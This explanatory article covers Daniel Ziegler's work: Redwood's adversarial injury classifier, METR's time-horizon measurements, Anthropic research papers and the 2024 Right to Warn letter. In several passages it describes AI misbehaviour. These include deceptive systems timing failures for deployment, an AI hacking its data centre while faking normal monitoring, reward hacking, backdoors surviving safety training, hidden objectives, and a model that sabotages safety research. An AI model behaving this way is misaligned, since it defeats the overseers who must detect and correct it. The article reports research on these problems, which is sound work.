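The failures also seemed to become milder, though the evidence is one researcher's ratings of only ten successful attacks on each classifier. The researcher didn't know which classifier each attack had fooled. In the worst attack on the baseline, a character is told to look at his hand because it's his only one. The worst attack on the last classifier only implies that someone's father has died.

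At the baseline's failure rate, someone reading random outputs would have to read about 33,000 to find one injury, while a contractor with the tool could produce one in 13 minutes. Ziegler told Filan that these two measurements each loosely matched a strategy open to a deceptive system. Such a system might wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training, which is why the team searched for unusual inputs. Or it might fail at random, rarely enough that it would probably get through training but often enough to fail eventually in use. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would guard against that.

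### "A little bit disappointing"

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many nines of reliability, as in 99.999%, but adversarial training hadn't measurably improved reliability on ordinary inputs. It had helped against the kinds of attack they trained on, though less than he would have liked, and they had likely made little progress against some other kinds of attack.

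He gave two main reasons, both about the task. The definition of injury was too broad, so the classifier had to get many ambiguous cases right. The labelling data support this, since labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test texts but about 10% of the adversarial ones. Ziegler wished the team had tested the classifier on a narrow set of clear injuries and used the broader definition only in training, as a safety margin.

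His other reason was that the classifier could fail by accident, simply by misunderstanding a story. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a post about the project on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. A character must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. In the next sentence the timer runs out, and the reader has to infer the injury. Failures like this should become rarer as models get more capable, whatever their goals. Ziegler was worried about catastrophes that require competence, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and making the monitoring look normal. A system is unlikely to do that by accident, so he wanted tasks in which failure requires deliberate and coherent action.

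In September 2022 Ziegler, writing under his forum name, dmz (2022), published a blunter assessment titled *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It corrected the team's first blog post about the results, which he and his colleagues now considered too positive. They regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved, and added a notice to the old post.

They also reported that a colleague had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a text in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. It also did poorly on the kind of text it had been trained on. It gave more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts held back for validation less than a 50% chance of containing an injury, although most of them did contain one. The team blamed this on using a small model with only about 6,000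 adversarial examples.

The post also gives a reason to doubt the doubled search times. The team suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' texts and to flag similar texts more readily. That would slow the same contractors if they reused their tricks, but do little to slow anyone else.

The team thought they should have retrained the classifier more often. They had updated it only once while contractors were using the tool, so a trick that got past it could keep working for a long time. They had also given contractors the wrong incentive by telling them to get the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text. Contractors therefore wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones.

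### Outside criticism

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also concluded that the project had failed to produce an unbeatable classifier, and he largely accepted the team's explanations. He added that even a perfect story filter would leave a much harder problem. Redwood could give its system a prompt and see what it wrote, but it is far from clear that anyone could observe what a superintelligent system would do in every situation that matters.

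Other critics thought the failure was predictable. A critical review of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to almost a decade of failed attempts to defend image classifiers. Even the best-defended classifiers misclassified more than half of the images in a standard test when the images were altered in barely visible ways. In a reply, dan h argued that text models were the better comparison and that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had been doing similar work before Redwood started, citing Adversarial NLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool language models.

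The point about precedence is fair, and Ziegler and colleagues cite Adversarial NLI. They argued that in most earlier projects, the task was hard enough for the model that people could easily beat it unaided, whereas in theirs, beating the model became hard enough that people needed help. Ziegler didn't claim much novelty for the general setup. The tool was one of the contributions that excited him most, and the evidence for it is good, since it cut the time needed to find each failure by 35% to 40%.

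The history of image classifiers was a reason to expect a hard problem, but hindsight can make the project's failure look inevitable. The failure is also weak evidence about whether adversarial training can work. The team used a small model, retrained it rarely and collected too many borderline examples, so the problem may have been the method or just how they applied it. They said they had not demonstrated a negative result.

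Fixing the task would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team moved to simpler problems where a program could check the answers. Ziegler suggested one such problem to Astral Codex Ten, training a classifier to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. After several months, the team had made less progress on these tasks than it wanted, and Redwood stopped pursuing them.

Filtering classifiers have since become a practical safeguard against misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a single method that worked on most of the forbidden questions. A participant in a public trial of a later version soon found such a method. Anthropic's 2026 successor to the system refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

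## After Redwood: agent evaluation, later papers and the 2024 letter on oversight

Ziegler went from Redwood to METR, where he led agent research, and had moved to Anthropic by 2025. The evidence for the move to Anthropic is the footnote "Anthropic. Work done at METR" attached to his name in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper's first version, released in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, already included that note, so he had probably changed jobs by then.

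Ziegler had probably not yet joined Anthropic in June 2024, when he signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter lists him only as "formerly OpenAI", while it lists another signatory, Neel Nanda, as "currently Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic". Ziegler's name on Anthropic-led papers doesn't show when he joined, since dblp lists one from as early as January 2024, before he signed the letter. His starting date and job title at Anthropic are undocumented, as is his role in 2026.

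### Measuring agents at METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded. According to METR's *Updates*, it became an independent nonprofit in December 2023. It aims to inform the public about what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It tests some models before release and reviews companies' risk reports. In 2026 its staff spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies, and found new weaknesses in both. METR depends on the companies' cooperation for much of this work, including access to their models.

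An agent here is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR researchers first try each model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the agent on a separate test set, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. METR's staff page doesn't describe Ziegler's projects, so it's unclear how much he contributed to this procedure.

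The time-horizon paper lists him as one of 26 authors. He comes last in a long, nearly alphabetical group in the middle of the list, so his position is weak evidence of how much he contributed, though he isn't among the ten people listed first. Three of his co-authors from Redwood, Seraphina Nix, Tao Lin and Lawrence Chan, also worked on it.

### Timing tasks with people

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Models soon approach 100% and researchers then need a harder test, so models released years apart are hard to compare. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

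They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds or less. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The longest takes 30 hours.

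METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Its own employees did the shortest tasks. The attempts, more than 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. If two people took one hour and four hours, for example, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

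Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and the fit gives *h* and β, the steepness of the curve. The value of *h* is the 50% time horizon because the bracket is zero when *t* = *h*, and σ(0) is one half.

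Suppose an invented agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%. The curve passes through 80% at about 24 minutes, so the agent's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Real models' 80% horizons were also four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

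A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

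### A doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Between those years the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029. Progress in 2024 and early 2025 seemed faster, which would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but that estimate rested on only seven models.

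The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If the test includes unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between an older model's horizon and a newer one's changes much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In contrast, a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

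Part of that uncertainty comes from counting only successful human attempts. People often failed at the long tasks, and those who succeeded may have been unusually quick, so the tasks may take people longer than their ratings suggest. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

Some doublings may also be harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

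### Tidy tasks and messy work

The main objection to the time horizon is that the tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores each task, so success must be clearly defined. The tasks involve no other people or agents, the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake seldom causes the agent to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that RL works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, so progress on them could be much faster than on work that needs judgment.

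Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these differences and tried to measure their effect. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. The exponential trend also appeared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, with a shorter doubling time of about 70 days.

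This is a good reply to the claim that the trend exists only on the tidiest tasks. It is a weaker reply to the broader objection, because a program scored the messier tasks too. The team didn't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of software engineers' work.

They also ran a small test on real problems from METR's own code, and METR staff judged the solutions by hand. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. A maintainer fixed one plotting error in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon is therefore best understood as two hours of work by a capable newcomer, which an experienced employee might finish in minutes.

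### The figures in 2026

By early 2026 the leading models were nearing the limit of what METR's test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The old trend of doubling every seven months, extended from o3, would have given only about five hours by then. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they took humans instead of timing them. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

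METR published its newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the 2025 paper's long-run figure was seven months. Four months is closer to the paper's estimate from 2024 models alone, 143 days.

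Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Models a year earlier had been "clearly below" METR's bar for designing evaluations, and METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a model can apparently clear it without producing something METR would use.

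Evidence from workplaces gives more support to the critics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations also relied on another index, so these multiples don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

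Naam's more troubling finding for Kwa and colleagues is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Their best reply in 2025 was that messy tasks lowered performance but not the rate of improvement. A few months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they are evidence against that reply.

### Papers led by Anthropic

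Ziegler is the eighth author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into a language model can survive standard safety training.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether investigators could discover that a model was pursuing a goal its developers hadn't intended. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams that didn't know about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The objective was a deliberately extreme version of a problem Ziegler had met at OpenAI, where models learned to get high scores from a flawed reward model. On dblp, he is listed in a group of five, after the two first authors and before a much longer, nearly alphabetical group. This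 suggests that he was one of the main contributors, though it doesn't show what he did.

Ziegler also co-authored *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), according to another bibliography site, csauthors.net, but his part in the work is unclear. The paper tests whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks will also misbehave elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking and trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its real products. The model learned to cheat, then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained, including trying to sabotage safety research. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating.

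### The right to warn

The letter Ziegler signed in June 2024 argued that AI companies know much more than the public about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments provide that oversight, it said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws help little because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks are not illegal.

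*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
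- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last was the most far-reaching. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to be free to go to the public if none did. William Saunders, another signatory, explained some of the terms in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are details that would help a competitor copy a system. Confidential information is broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Staff could therefore disclose that a safety test had gone badly without revealing how to build the model.

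Thirteen people signed the letter, six of them anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it.

The Associated Press (AP) described Ziegler as one of the organisers. In an AP interview published by Newsday, he said he had not been afraid to speak up inside OpenAI when he worked there, from 2018 to 2021. In 2024, he worried that the race to commercialise AI was pressuring OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks. He mentioned unfairness, misuse, job losses and manipulation as well as catastrophes. He wanted more oversight and transparency at all the leading companies, and said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI".

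His fellow organiser Daniel Kokotajlo was harsher. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI earlier that year after losing hope that it would act responsibly. Ziegler had been out of the company for about three years, so his remarks are better evidence of how he saw the industry than of conditions inside OpenAI in 2024.

OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The hotline met only part of the second request, since the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation.

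Before the letter appeared, OpenAI had released all former employees from exit terms under which they risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. It did so after an outcry on social media. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Anthropic would not enforce its past non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

Legal protection has come more slowly. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks for reporting such a danger to the authorities. It does not protect them if they tell the public. The act also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting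 channel.
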